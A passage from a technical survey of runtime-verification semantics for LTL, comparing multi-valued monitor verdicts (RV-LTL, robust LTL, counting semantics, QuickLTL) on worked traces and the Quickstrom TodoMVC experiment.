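| 2 | {p1} | ⊤FG | ⊥FG | FG p1 | ⊤FG |
| 3 | {p2} | ⊥FG | ⊤FG | None | ⊥FG |

If server 1 instead stayed in charge from step 2 on, FG p1 would qualify at every later step, and the disjunction would stay at ⊤FG.

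The table's verdicts on the disjunction agree with the paper's introduction, which gives ⊥FG after every prefix of even length. The formal definition is slightly stricter, since it also applies a breakpoint to "eventually" and gives FG p1 the verdict ⊤FG only once p1 has held for two steps in a row. Under that definition, both halves of the disjunction stay at ⊥FG on the swapping run, so the disjunction does too. Both versions give ⊥FG infinitely often, which is the correct result for a persistence formula that the run violates.

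"Until" needs a breakpoint for the same reason as "or". Morgenstern and colleagues give the example a U (FG b ∨ FG c), on a run where a always holds while b and c alternate. This run violates the formula, but a monitor without a breakpoint could restart the evaluation of the right-hand side at each new state, and would then output ⊤FG at every step.

With these rules they proved that an infinite run satisfies a persistence formula exactly when only finitely many of its prefixes get a negative verdict. The proof works up from short formulas to longer ones, and "or" is the interesting case:

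- If the disjunction has a last breakpoint, at least one half stays positive at every step after it. The theorem already holds for that shorter formula, so the run satisfies that half and therefore the disjunction.
- If the run satisfies one of the halves, that half is positive from some step on. Any breakpoint after that step must be the last, because this half then qualifies for ever.

For recurrence formulas, the monitor evaluates the negation, which is a persistence formula, and reverses the verdict. A run satisfies a recurrence formula exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes get a positive verdict. This method corrects the error with the two databases. The negation of that requirement is that the agent leaves a connection to one database or the other open forever, which is a disjunction of two persistence formulas that alternate, as in the server example. The negation gets ⊥FG infinitely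 often, so the requirement gets ⊤GF infinitely often.

The theorems concern whole infinite runs. They do not make the verdict at any particular step more reliable or limit how long a wrong verdict can last. The user also has to know the formula's class to interpret the verdicts. Repeated returns to ⊥FG are a bad sign for a persistence formula, but repeated returns to ⊥GF are harmless for a recurrence formula as long as ⊤GF also keeps returning.

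### Tuples of five-valued verdicts

Some requirements belong to neither class. For example, "if the tests pass infinitely often, the agent files reports infinitely often" is equivalent to FG ¬pass ∨ GF report, the disjunction of a persistence formula and a recurrence formula. Boolean combinations of the two classes form the reactivity class, which contains every LTL property.

For a single disjunction of this kind, Morgenstern and colleagues use five verdicts: ⊤, ⊥, ⊤FG, ⊤GF and an undecided negative verdict. The monitor outputs ⊤FG while the persistence half is positive. A report that arrives during that time does not show in the output, so the monitor remembers it and outputs ⊤GF at the next step where the persistence half is negative. The run satisfies the disjunction exactly when ⊤GF occurs infinitely often or all but finitely many verdicts are ⊤FG or ⊤.

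A general formula is a conjunction of k such disjunctions, and its verdict is a tuple with one five-valued entry per disjunction. With three disjunctions there are up to 125 possible tuples. Morgenstern and colleagues suspect that a correct semantics must have this many values.

That depends on how a user may read the sequence of verdicts. Every LTL formula has a deterministic parity automaton, whose states are numbered so that a run satisfies the formula exactly when the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. A monitor could output these numbers as its verdicts and would need only about 2k of them. They would be harder to interpret than ⊤FG or ⊤GF, though, because a single number tells a user little about how the run is going.

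### Why no monitor can settle on P3

The class-specific verdicts can still alternate forever. A better choice of verdicts cannot prevent this for P3, which requires the agent to close every connection it opens.

To see why, sort the verdicts of any monitor into those that lean towards true and those that lean towards false. Suppose that on every infinite run the verdicts eventually lean the right way and stay there. Then someone can construct a run that defeats the monitor:

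1. The agent opens a connection and then does nothing. If this continued for ever, the run would violate P3, so the verdict must lean towards false at some step.
2. At the step after that, the agent closes the connection and again does nothing. If this continued for ever, the run would satisfy P3, so the verdict must lean towards true at some later step.
3. The agent opens another connection, and the cycle repeats.

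The resulting infinite run satisfies P3, because the agent closes every connection. But the verdict leans towards false once in every cycle, so it never settles, which contradicts the assumption. The argument holds for any number of verdicts and any amount of memory. It also works for P4, with tests that pass until the verdict leans towards true and then fail until it leans towards false.

The general limit follows from the same assumption. Let S be the set of prefixes after which the verdict leans towards true. If a run satisfies the formula, all but finitely many of its prefixes belong to S. If it violates the formula, only finitely many do. The formula therefore meets two conditions at once:

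- A run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many prefixes belong to S, which makes it a recurrence property.
- A run satisfies it exactly when all but finitely many prefixes belong to S, which makes it a persistence property.

In topology, safety properties are the closed sets of infinite traces and guarantee properties are the open sets. Persistence properties are countable unions of closed sets, called F-sigma sets, and recurrence properties are countable intersections of open sets, called G-delta sets. *An Effective Property of ω-Rational Functions* (2018) states that a set of infinite traces is G-delta exactly when it consists of the traces with infinitely many prefixes in some fixed set of finite traces. A formula whose verdicts always settle correctly must be both F-sigma and G-delta, which in LTL makes it an obligation property.

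Henzinger and Saraç (2021), in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, measured how often the verdict has to change for properties in the obligation class. Any obligation property is a conjunction of k clauses, each of which is a disjunction of a safety property and a guarantee property. They proved that a monitor can reach the right answer on every run with at most 2k verdict changes if and only if the property has k or fewer such clauses. For example, G ¬del ∨ F report has one clause, so its verdict can change at most twice, from true to false when the agent deletes something and back to true when it files a report.

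The restriction to LTL matters because a requirement outside LTL could use the number of steps before the first report to determine how many clauses apply afterwards. A monitor could settle correctly on every run, but no fixed limit on the number of verdict changes would cover all runs, so the requirement would not be an obligation property. No LTL formula can express it, because the formula's automaton has only finitely many states. Henzinger and Saraç also summarise their result as saying that verdicts can settle on every run only for obligation properties, but their proof assumes a fixed limit on the number of changes.

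For recurrence and persistence properties outside the obligation class, correctness on one side is the best possible result. Henzinger and Saraç proved that a monitor can output "true" infinitely often on exactly the satisfying runs if and only if the requirement is a recurrence property, and "false" infinitely often on exactly the violating runs if and only if it is a persistence property. The verdicts of Morgenstern and colleagues reach both limits. Falcone and colleagues' definition makes every linear-time property "monitorable" with four verdicts, so calling a property monitorable does not imply that its verdicts ever settle.

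The run that defeats a monitor for P3 requires an agent to act at exactly the wrong moments. In some random systems such runs have probability zero, so a monitor can still settle correctly almost surely. Even without assumptions about the system, an engineer can find out in advance whether a settling monitor exists. The 2018 paper cites Lawrence Landweber's 1969 result that a program can decide whether a regular set of infinite traces, such as the set that satisfies an LTL formula, is F-sigma or G-delta. *An Efficient Normalisation Procedure for Linear Temporal Logic* (2020) adds that if the set is both, some LTL formula from the syntactic class for obligations expresses the same requirement, even if the original formula is outside that class.

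## More than four verdicts, 2014 to 2020

RV-LTL divides undecided prefixes into only two groups, according to whether the requirement would hold if the run ended now. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers developed separate verdict domains for four things this division leaves out: how much of the latest state a monitor has seen, how badly the run has already violated the requirement, how long the system took to meet earlier obligations, and which definitive verdicts are still possible.

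### Several monitors that may crash

A single monitor stops working if its machine crashes, so engineers may use several, each observing some of the propositions. The monitors run at different speeds, and none can safely wait for another because it cannot tell a slow monitor from a crashed one. They therefore judge the same state from different information, and a result in distributed computing shows that they cannot always agree on a common view. Each can only output its own verdict, and someone must work out from these verdicts what one monitor with all the information would have output.

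In 2014 Pierre Fraigniaud, Sergio Rajsbaum and Corentin Travers studied how many different verdicts, or "opinions", such monitors need to judge a single state. The number depends on the condition they are checking, and no fixed number is enough for every condition. Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, extended this result to LTL requirements on whole traces. In their basic algorithm, every monitor does the following at each step:

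1. It reads what all the monitors recorded about earlier states, so that they agree on the past.
2. It observes some of the propositions in the latest state.
3. It writes what it observed to a shared memory, then reads everything the memory contains about the latest state.
4. It outputs the RV-LTL verdict. In the paper's examples, it treats any proposition it still doesn't know as false.

This algorithm needs more than the four RV-LTL verdicts, even for P3. Suppose no earlier connection is open, monitor A observes whether the agent opens a connection, and monitor B observes whether the agent closes one.

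| Latest state | Which monitor finishes first | A's verdict | B's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {open, close} | A, before it can learn of the close | ⊥p | ⊤p | ⊤p |
| {open} | B, before it can learn of the open | ⊥p | ⊤p | ⊥p |

In both cases, neither monitor crashes and together they observe everything. A outputs ⊥p and B outputs ⊤p each time, but the correct verdicts differ. No rule for combining the two outputs can therefore be correct in both cases, even if it distinguishes A's output from B's.

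Bonakdarpour and colleagues use a different example, in which r is a request and a is its acknowledgement. The formula G(¬r ∧ ¬a) ∨ ((¬a U r) ∧ F a) means that either no request or acknowledgement ever occurs, or an acknowledgement eventually comes and a request comes no later than the first one. Four verdicts are enough for this formula, because a monitor that has observed both r and a outputs ⊤, which overrides any other verdict. They are not enough for the conjunction of two such formulas with separate requests, because observing the first request and its acknowledgement no longer settles the whole formula, so the same difficulty arises as with P3.

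The remedy is to make each output depend on how much the monitor has seen. For P3, three labels are enough. If no earlier connection is open, a monitor outputs 0 if it has seen no open, 1 if it has seen an open but no close, and 2 if it has seen both. If an earlier connection is still open, the monitor outputs 1 until it sees a close, and 2 once it does. The monitor that reads the memory last has seen the most, and no other monitor can have a higher label. The highest label therefore gives the right verdict, with 1 meaning ⊥p and 0 or 2 meaning ⊤p. In the table, the labels are 1 and 2 in the first row, which gives ⊤p, and 1 and 0 in the second, which gives ⊥p.

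Bonakdarpour and colleagues generalise this idea with what they call the alternation number. Every proposition in the latest state starts as unknown, and the values are revealed in stages. The alternation number is the most times the FLTL verdict can change during this process, over all prefixes and all orders of revealing. It is 2 for P3, whose verdict can change when the open becomes known and again when the close does, and 4 for the formula with two requests. It does not count verdict changes from one step of the run to the next, which for P3 have no limit.

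Each of their monitors outputs ⊤, ⊥, ⊤ᵢ or ⊥ᵢ, where i is the alternation count for that monitor's view of the state. If no monitor outputs ⊤ or ⊥, the verdict with the highest i is correct. This works because one of any two views always contains the other. The fuller view's count is at least as high as the other's, and strictly higher if their verdicts differ.

For a formula with alternation number ℓ, this method needs up to 2ℓ + 4 verdicts. Fixing an order between ⊤ᵢ and ⊥ᵢ divides the counts between them and reduces the total to 2⌈ℓ/2⌉ + 4. This total is close to the lower bound. For every k, there is a formula with alternation number 2k that more than 2k monitors cannot monitor correctly with 2k or fewer verdicts, however often they communicate at each step. So a formula with alternation number 4 may need five verdicts, and eight are always enough.

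The proof of the lower bound uses a formula about k + 1 kinds of request. The system must acknowledge at least one kind and at most k, and must never acknowledge a request before it comes. If monitors could check this formula with 2k verdicts, they could also solve an election problem in which each process knows one candidate and one winner. The processes' outputs together must show whether every winner was a candidate and whether there were between 1 and k winners. Each process could treat its candidate as a request and its winner as an acknowledgement, then run the monitor. Earlier work had shown that more than 2k processes cannot solve the election problem with only 2k different outputs.

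Bonakdarpour and colleagues also write that no four verdicts of any kind would suffice for their two-request formula. Their proof does not quite establish this, because it concerns the election-like formula and needs at least five monitors, while the worked example has two monitors. The P3 example likewise shows only that RV-LTL's particular verdicts are unsuitable, since three better-chosen labels succeed.

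The results assume that all the monitors finish their work before the system changes state. The combined verdict has to be correct only at steps during which no monitor crashes. The model excludes monitors that output false information. Under these conditions, a user can use the index i to judge how far to trust one monitor's verdict against another's. The index gives no further information about the future of the run, because the combined verdict is still an RV-LTL verdict.

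### Degrees of violation

Once a run has violated a requirement, an RV-LTL monitor outputs ⊥ for ever. A run in which one test fails then looks the same as a run in which every test fails. Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced robust LTL in 2016 to separate such cases. It replaces true and false with values made of four bits. For "the tests always pass", the bits have these meanings:

| Bit | Formula | The bit is 1 if the tests pass |
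|---|---|---|
| First | G pass | Always |
| Second | FG pass | Always, from some point on |
| Third | GF pass | Infinitely often |
| Fourth | F pass | At least once |

Each condition implies the ones below it, so a 1 can never come before a 0. This leaves five values, from 1111 when the tests always pass to 0000 when they never do. If the tests alternate between passing and failing forever, the value is 0011.

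These values apply to infinite runs. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) adapted them to monitoring by treating each bit as LTL3 treats a formula. A bit is 1 or 0 if it has that value on every infinite continuation, and ? otherwise. Each bit is therefore impartial and anticipatory. On the agent's run, the monitors give the following verdicts.

| After step | G pass, "the tests always pass" | G ¬del, "the agent never deletes data" |
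|---|---|---|
| Before the run | ???? | ???? |
| 0 | 0??? | ???1 |
| 1 | 0??1 | ???1 |
| 2 to 5 | 0??1 | 0??1 |

The failed test at step 0 settles the first bit for G pass, and the passed test at step 1 settles the fourth. An RV-LTL monitor would output ⊥ after each step. Mascle and colleagues describe a drone that should always fly stably but wobbles during take-off. An ordinary monitor reports a violation and never changes its verdict, while the robust monitor also shows when the drone first flies stably.

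The second and third bits are still ? after step 5, and they will stay ? for these two formulas because the tests or the deletions could stop or continue for ever. So the robust monitor shows that the run has violated the strict requirement, but not whether the system has recovered permanently. RV-LTL's presumptive verdicts at least describe the current state of an undecided formula, so someone who wants to follow a recovery could monitor FG pass with RV-LTL alongside G pass.

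Mascle and colleagues proved that, for any formula, a monitor can never output 0011 or 0001. If a prefix is followed by empty states for ever, the run's second and third bits are equal, so no prefix can settle them as 0 and 1, which rules out 0011. If a run repeats the same non-empty prefix for ever, its third and fourth bits are equal, which rules out 0001. The first argument resembles the reason RV-LTL cannot distinguish "infinitely often" from "always, from some point on".

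Robust LTL also changes the meaning of "if … then". Suppose the requirement is that if the network is always up, then the server always responds. In ordinary LTL, a single network failure makes the requirement true, and the server never has to respond again. In robust LTL, the server's failures must be no worse than the network's. For example, if the network stays up from some point on, the server must always respond from some point on.

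Mascle and colleagues tested their method on the formulas that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had used for LTL3, about 44% of which had an ugly prefix. All the formulas were monitorable under the robust semantics, so even those with an ugly prefix gained a monitor that can give some definite information. The monitor construction is doubly exponential in the worst case, as it is for LTL3.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a formula counts as monitorable if at least one of its four bits can still be settled after any prefix that has settled none. The journal version of *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* works out the bits for request-and-response requirements, and applying them to P3 shows that the settled bit may mean little. The first bit is P3 itself. The second requires the agent to close every connection it opens from some point on. The fourth requires only one step at which the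 agent either opens no connection or closes one then or later. Step 1 of the agent's run meets this condition because the agent opens no connection there. The verdict changes from ???? to ???1 and then stays the same whether or not the agent closes its connections, so a user learns nothing from it about unclosed connections.

In robust LTL, any value other than 1111 counts as some degree of violation, so its negation is 1111, while the negation of 1111 is 0000. Negating 0111 twice therefore gives 0000, so the values do not form a de Morgan lattice with this negation. Negating a formula can also make it unmonitorable. The robust monitor for GF pass can determine the fourth bit, but the monitor for ¬GF pass always outputs ????. A formula that holds on every trace in ordinary LTL can also stay at ???? forever after some prefix, because robust LTL does not preserve all of LTL's equivalences.

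### Learning from earlier waits

At step 4 of its run, the agent opens a connection, and RV-LTL immediately gives P3 the verdict "presumably false". The agent closed its previous connection after three steps, so there is no reason yet to suspect that it has forgotten to close this one. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed verdicts that take such evidence into account by comparing the current wait with the longest successful wait so far.

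For each formula and each step i, the monitor calculates a pair (s, f). The number s is the smallest number of steps, counted from i, that it could take to confirm the formula, and f is the smallest number that it could take to refute it. The symbol ∞ means that only an infinite continuation could do so, and a dash means that no continuation could. The main rules are:

- **Propositions.** A proposition gets (0, –) if it holds at step i and (–, 0) if it does not. Beyond the end of the trace it gets (0, 0), because it could turn out either way.
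- **Not.** Negation swaps s and f.
- **Or.** The monitor takes the smaller s, since confirming one part is enough, and the larger f, since both parts must fail.
- **Next.** The monitor takes the pair from step i + 1 and adds 1 to each number.
- **Eventually.** The monitor applies F φ ≡ φ ∨ XF φ up to the end of the trace. Beyond it, (–, ∞) stands for the rest of the run.

After step 5 of the agent's run, these rules give the following pairs for the parts of P3.

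| Step | What happens | F close | open → F close | Verdict on open → F close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open | (3, –) | (3, –) | ⊤ |
| 1 | Neither | (2, –) | (0, –) | ⊤ |
| 2 | Neither | (1, –) | (0, –) | ⊤ |
| 3 | Close | (0, –) | (0, –) | ⊤ |
| 4 | Open | (2, ∞) | (2, ∞) | ⊤p |
| 5 | Neither | (1, ∞) | (0, –) | ⊤ |
| Beyond the end | Not yet known | (0, ∞) | (0, ∞) | ⊤p |

The connection opened at step 4 could close at step 6 at the earliest, after a wait of 2. The longest earlier wait was 3, so the monitor predicts that the agent will close this one as well. P3 must hold at every step, so it takes the lowest verdict in the last column, ⊤p. If the connection is still open after step 6, the shortest possible wait is 3 and the verdict stays the same. If it is still open after step 7, the shortest possible wait is 4, longer than any earlier wait, and the verdict becomes ⊥p.

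The same method works for P4, "from some point on the tests always pass", where it compares the current series of passed tests with earlier series that ended in a failure.

| After step | P3, RV-LTL | P3, counting | P4, RV-LTL | P4, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⊥p | ⊥p | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 1 | ⊥p | ⊥p | ⊤p | ⊤p |
| 2 | ⊥p | ⊥p | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 3 | ⊤p | ⊤p | ⊤p | ⊥p |
| 4 | ⊥p | ⊤p | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 5 | ⊥p | ⊤p | ⊤p | ⊥p |

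At step 1 the tests pass for the first time, so the monitor has no earlier series for comparison. By step 3 one series of length 1 has ended in a failure, so another single pass is no longer enough for a positive verdict. If the tests keep alternating, the verdict stays at ⊥p, which is correct for that infinite run.

Early verdicts are based on very little evidence. During the agent's first wait, the monitor has no earlier wait to compare with, so it uses the parts of the formula instead. It has not yet observed a close, so it predicts that none will come. Some later proposals address this weakness by requiring a minimum number of steps before a monitor may give a presumptive verdict.

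Bartocci and colleagues keep "inconclusive" (?) as a fifth verdict, between ⊥p and ⊤p, for cases where the past supports neither prediction. For example, XX pass requires the tests to pass at step 2. After steps 0 and 1, the monitor has seen one failure and one pass, so it outputs "inconclusive". RV-LTL would output ⊥p because the trace has no third state.

The method also corrects both errors that Morgenstern and colleagues found in RV-LTL. If two servers swap at every step, the verdict on "the same server is eventually always in charge" is ⊥p from the third step on. If an agent closes each connection to either of two databases one step after opening it, the verdict on the combined requirement is ⊤p from the third step on. Bartocci and colleagues include close variants of both cases in their examples. A user must know the formula's class to interpret the verdicts of Morgenstern and colleagues,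 but not to interpret this method's verdicts.

No monitor, including the counting method, can reach and keep the correct verdict on P3 for every run. The counting method can switch verdicts for ever only on a run whose successful waits keep getting longer. If the agent leaves a connection open for ever, the wait eventually exceeds all earlier ones and the verdict stays at ⊥p. If the agent closes every connection and the waits are bounded, the longest wait eventually stops growing and the verdict stays at ⊤p. Bartocci and colleagues mention a system in which p occurs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This run satisfies GF p, but they estimate that the verdict is wrong about half the time.

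This improvement requires unbounded memory. A monitor for P3 must store the longest wait so far, which can be any number, so no Moore machine with finitely many states can produce these verdicts. A practical monitor could cap the stored number, but it would then misclassify sufficiently long successful waits as failures.

The definitive verdicts are also weaker than those of LTL3. Bartocci and colleagues calculate them from the parts of the formula in polynomial time. Finding the exact LTL3 verdict, by contrast, is PSPACE-complete, and no polynomial-time method is known for such problems. The calculated verdicts are never premature, but they can come late or not at all. On the empty trace, for example, p ∨ ¬p gets ? although it is true of every trace. The method is therefore impartial but not anticipatory, like the "pending" and "holds" levels of PSL.

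Equivalent formulas can also get opposite presumptive verdicts. Bartocci and colleagues show this with a six-step trace in which *a* holds at the first four steps and *b* at the first, third and fifth.

| Formula | Comparison at the last step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| G(F a ∨ F b) | One of the two has always held at once, so a wait of 1 is too long | ⊥p |
| GF a ∨ GF b | b has returned after a wait of 1 before, so a wait of 1 is normal | ⊤p |

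Both formulas require a or b to occur infinitely often. With the first, the monitor combines a and b before it compares waits, so the quicker of the two determines what counts as a normal wait. With the second, it compares each proposition's wait with that proposition's own earlier waits. A related error occurs when a system switches between a fast and a slow mode. The longest wait comes from the slow mode, and the monitor then accepts the same wait in the fast mode, where it might indicate failure.

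Bartocci and colleagues claim that their verdicts "closely follow human intuition", but they ran no experiments with users or real systems. Their evidence is a comparison of ten pairs of formulas and traces, including the pairs that expose the method's weaknesses. LTL3 outputs ? for all ten. The examples show that the method can use information that RV-LTL discards, but they cannot show how often its predictions are right. Measuring that would require cutting off recorded runs at many points and comparing the verdicts with what happened next. Bartocci and colleagues suggest improving the predictions with a database of earlier traces, which could also be used for this test.

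### Which definitive verdicts are still possible

In 2020 Zhe Chen and colleagues proposed four-valued monitorability, which divides "?", the verdict for an undecided prefix, according to which definitive verdicts later steps could still produce.

| Definitive verdicts still possible | Example |
|---|---|
| Both | P1, before any approval or deletion |
| Only true | P2, before any report |
| Only false | G ¬del, before any deletion |
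| Neither | P3 and P4, after any prefix |

The four groups, together with ⊤ and ⊥, give six possible outputs. A tool can find the output for each state of the LTL3 machine with two backward searches, one from the states that output ⊤ and one from those that output ⊥. Which searches reach a ? state determines its group. The monitor needs no more states than before.

These outputs involve no presumption. Once a definitive verdict becomes impossible, it stays impossible as the run continues, so the monitor never retracts what it has ruled out. For X ok ∨ GF pass, the output is "only true" at the start and becomes "neither" if ok does not hold at the second step. A monitor used only to find definitive verdicts can then stop. An RV-LTL monitor outputs ⊤p or ⊥p after such a prefix, without indicating that a definitive verdict is no longer possible.

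The differences between the verdict domains are easiest to see after step 4 of the run, when the agent has opened its second connection, the tests have just failed, and no report has come.

| Requirement | RV-LTL | Robust LTL | Counting | Definitive verdicts still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2: eventually a report | ⊥p | ???? | ⊥p | Only true |
| P3: every open has a later close | ⊥p | ???1 | ⊤p | Neither |
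| P4: from some point on the tests pass | ⊥p | ???1 | ⊥p | Neither |
| G ¬del: no deletion at all | ⊥ | 0??1 | ⊥ | Already false |

RV-LTL gives P2, P3 and P4 the same verdict. A single report would permanently overturn the verdict for P2, but no later event can settle P3 or P4. The counting verdict also shows that the open connection is still within the agent's usual time, whereas the tests have never passed twice in a row. Robust LTL adds the most in the last row, where it shows that some steps had no deletion even though the strict requirement has failed.

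A tool could output several of these together. For G ¬del ∨ F report after a deletion, RV-LTL's ⊥p indicates that the agent still has to report, and "only true" indicates that no monitor can ever confirm a violation. An operator who waited for a definitive "false" would never intervene, so any decision to intervene has to rest on the presumptive verdict or on a deadline.

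## Requiring enough steps before presuming, 2022 to 2026

An RV-LTL monitor gives a verdict after every step, however little it has seen. A test tool drives the system itself, so it can produce another step whenever it needs one. *Quickstrom* (O'Connor and Wickström, 2022) builds on this idea with QuickLTL, a logic in which the formula specifies how many states a test must examine before the tool may give a presumptive verdict.

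### Tests that stop at a bad moment

Quickstrom tests web applications. An engineer writes the requirements and lists the actions a user can take, such as clicking a button. The tool performs randomly chosen actions and checks the requirements on the resulting trace. Each action adds a state to the trace, and so does each change the application makes by itself.

A specification might require that a menu never stay disabled forever, written GF on, where "on" means that the menu is enabled. RV-LTL evaluates this formula as if the trace were complete, so the verdict depends only on the last state. If the menu alternates between on and off, the run satisfies the requirement, but a test that ends in an off state gets ⊥p. A tool that stops at a random step would report a false alarm in about half of its tests.

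O'Connor and Wickström accept RV-LTL for monitoring but consider it insufficient for testing. Amjad and colleagues repeated the objection in 2024 and 2026, but O'Connor is one of them, so this is not independent support. The objection is stronger for tests because a test ends with a single pass or fail, so the last state decides the result. Someone watching a monitor sees ⊤p return repeatedly, which is the right sign for a recurrence property.

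### A next state that must exist

QuickLTL has FLTL's strong next X, which defaults to false at the last state, and weak next X̄, which defaults to true. It adds a "required next", written ⊙, which has no default. If ⊙ φ remains, the tool has to perform another action and evaluate φ on the new state. Negation exchanges X and X̄ but leaves ⊙ unchanged.

Each temporal operator carries a number, which determines how many required nexts it produces:

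- Gₙ₊₁ φ = φ ∧ ⊙ Gₙ φ, and G₀ φ = φ ∧ X̄ G₀ φ.
- Fₙ₊₁ φ = φ ∨ ⊙ Fₙ φ, and F₀ φ = φ ∨ X F₀ φ.

"Until" and "release" follow the same pattern. With every number at 0, these are the unwinding rules of FLTL.

The tool evaluates a formula by formula progression, in a loop:

1. It unrolls the formula with the rules above and replaces each proposition with its truth value in the latest state.
2. It simplifies the result. If only true or false remains, the verdict is definitive and the test ends.
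3. Otherwise, every remaining part begins with some "next". If any of these is ⊙, the tool produces another state, strips off the "next" operators and returns to the first step. If none is, it counts the parts under X̄ as true and those under X as false, which gives the presumptive verdict.

Progression can make formulas grow exponentially with the number of steps. O'Connor and Wickström found that simplifying at every step prevented this in their case studies, where traces rarely exceeded a few hundred states.

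The simplifier uses only basic identities, so definitive verdicts can come late. For example, after a state without p, the contradiction F₀ p ∧ G₀ ¬p becomes X F₀ p ∧ X̄ G₀ ¬p, which gives ⊥p, whereas RV-LTL gives ⊥ from the start. O'Connor and Wickström call QuickLTL a superset of RV-LTL, which is true of its operators but, with this simplifier, not of all its verdicts.

### "Always (100) eventually (5)"

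For the menu, O'Connor and Wickström propose G₁₀₀ F₅ on. Suppose the menu is on at every step except 1, 2 and 100.

| Step | Menu | What remains after simplifying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | ⊙ G₉₉ F₅ on | Another state needed |
| 1 | Off | ⊙ F₄ on ∧ ⊙ G₉₈ F₅ on | Another state needed |
| 2 | Off | ⊙ F₃ on ∧ ⊙ F₄ on ∧ ⊙ G₉₇ F₅ on | Another state needed |
| 3 | On | ⊙ G₉₆ F₅ on | Another state needed |
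| 99 | On | ⊙ G₀ F₅ on | Another state needed |
| 100 | Off | ⊙ F₄ on ∧ X̄ G₀ F₅ on | Another state needed |
| 101 | On | X̄ G₀ F₅ on | ⊤p |

The outer "always" starts a new F₅ on at every step. Two of these are unresolved after step 2, and both become true when the menu returns at step 3. The whole formula never gets a definitive verdict, because a part beginning with G always remains. F₅ on by itself would get ⊤ at the first state where the menu is on, and G₁₀₀ on would get ⊥ at the first state where the menu is off.

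At step 100, RV-LTL would output ⊥p. QuickLTL requires another state instead, and it outputs ⊤p when the menu returns at step 101. If the menu had been on at step 100, the test could have ended there, after 101 states. O'Connor and Wickström say the number 100 requires at least 100 states, but their rules require at least 101, because G₁ still produces a required next.

They also write that the false alarms disappear as long as the menu returns within five states. Under their rules, the formula can never get ⊥p, so both false and true alarms disappear however long the menu takes. Whenever the menu is off, the newest F₅ requires another state, and whenever it is on, every outstanding F becomes true. If the menu breaks and stays off, which is the fault an engineer wants to catch, the tool requires more states forever. The number 5 has no effect either, since F₁ or F₅₀₀ would give the same results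 at the same steps.

Requirements with a trigger can avoid this problem. O'Connor and Wickström specify a three-minute egg timer with G₄₀₀(start → F₃₆₀ stopped). A user can press start only while the timer is stopped, so if the timer hangs while running, no new obligation begins. The subscript on the existing F counts down to 0, and once the subscript on G has also reached 0, the verdict is ⊥p.

A small change to the third step of the loop would also fix the menu formula. The tool could count each part under ⊙ as unknown and combine the parts with the three-valued "and" and "or". Once the menu has been off for six states in a row, the oldest obligation has become X F₀ on, which counts as false and makes the conjunction false. The verdict is then ⊥p, so the number 5 affects the verdict.

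### The TodoMVC experiment

O'Connor and Wickström evaluated Quickstrom on TodoMVC, a to-do list application that developers have built in many web frameworks so that others can compare the frameworks. They turned the English description that all versions should follow into a 300-line formal specification. It defines the initial state, the permitted transitions, such as adding an item or changing the filter, and invariants, which mostly require parts of the interface to be present. It leaves out the rule that the list must survive a page reload.

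They tested 43 implementations, of which 23 passed and 20 failed. The 47% failure rate fits the "almost half" in the paper's abstract better than the "over one third" in its introduction, and is below the "more than half" in Wickström's *There and Back Again* (2026). Mature and beta implementations failed at almost the same rate (12 of 26 and 8 of 17).

Some failures were missing features, such as checkboxes or filter controls. Others were simple mistakes, such as accepting blank items or getting the plural wrong in the item count. Half of the 14 kinds of problem showed up only after a less obvious series of actions. In one implementation, a user could edit a new item, erase its text and press Enter, which appeared to delete it. Clicking "Toggle all" then brought it back.

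Two kinds of failure depend on how one reads the English description. In the first, which O'Connor and Wickström call "dubious", an implementation briefly shows an empty list while adding an item. In the second, the most common fault, four implementations lost half-typed text when the user changed the filter or removed the last item. The description does not explicitly forbid clearing the text on a filter change, but they reasonably assumed that a filter should leave it alone.

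The specification contains only safety properties, so each of the 20 failures Quickstrom reported was definitive, backed by a concrete counterexample. The experiment is good evidence that random testing against temporal formulas finds bugs. It did not test whether requiring a minimum number of steps prevents false alarms, because stopping a test too early could not cause a false alarm for any of these formulas.

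The numbers affected how many faults the tool missed. O'Connor and Wickström ran each implementation ten times at each of several settings. At 50, the tool found every fault in at least one run, but it missed the more intricate ones in other runs. At 100, the default, it found the vast majority reliably, and a passing test took about 42 seconds. Raising the setting increased test time linearly but accuracy only logarithmically. These measurements give an error rate for ⊤p, at least with this application and this way of choosing actions.

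### When someone else stops the run

QuickLTL works only if the observer can obtain another state. If an operator kills the application at step 100 of the menu example, the formula ⊙ F₄ on ∧ X̄ G₀ F₅ on remains, but no state will follow. The required next, ⊙, has no default, so the published logic gives no verdict for this trace. Treating ⊙ as the strong next would bring back the false alarm, while treating it as the weak next would give ⊤p even though the menu is off and the tool has not observed enough states to determine whether it will return.

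It is more accurate to report that the trace is too short. The three-valued rule suggested above does this by giving "unknown" at step 100. The monitor then has five verdicts, and the fifth means that the run ended before the engineer's minimum was met. If the run stops at an unlucky point, the user now gets no answer instead of a wrong one. The leftover formula is also worth keeping because it shows what was outstanding when the run stopped.

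How often this happens depends on the numbers in the formula. For example, P3 can be written as G₅(open → Fₙ close) and checked on the database agent's six-step run. If someone stops the agent after step 5, the outer minimum of five steps has been met, but the connection from step 4 is still open. The verdict is then ⊥p if n is 0 or 1, and "unknown" if n is 2 or more. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, and only the engineer's estimate of a normal wait differs. The agent took three steps to close its first connection, so n should be at least 3. Bartocci and colleagues' counting semantics derives this number from the run, while QuickLTL requires someone to supply it in advance.

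The numbers do not change which infinite runs satisfy the requirement. A close at the twentieth step still fulfils F₅ close, so the 5 is not a deadline. The numbers do change the meaning of ⊥p. RV-LTL can give this verdict one step after the agent opens a connection, whereas here it means that the agent has had at least n further steps to close it. No number makes the verdict safe for every system, because a correct system can always be slower than the engineer expected.

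The required number of steps must also allow for how the tool counts them. The egg timer runs for 180 seconds, but its formula allows 360 further states because ticks and user actions both add states. The tool's actions can also prevent the awaited event. If the tool keeps pressing start and stop within the same second, some correct timers never reach zero, so O'Connor and Wickström exclude the stop button when they test whether time runs out.

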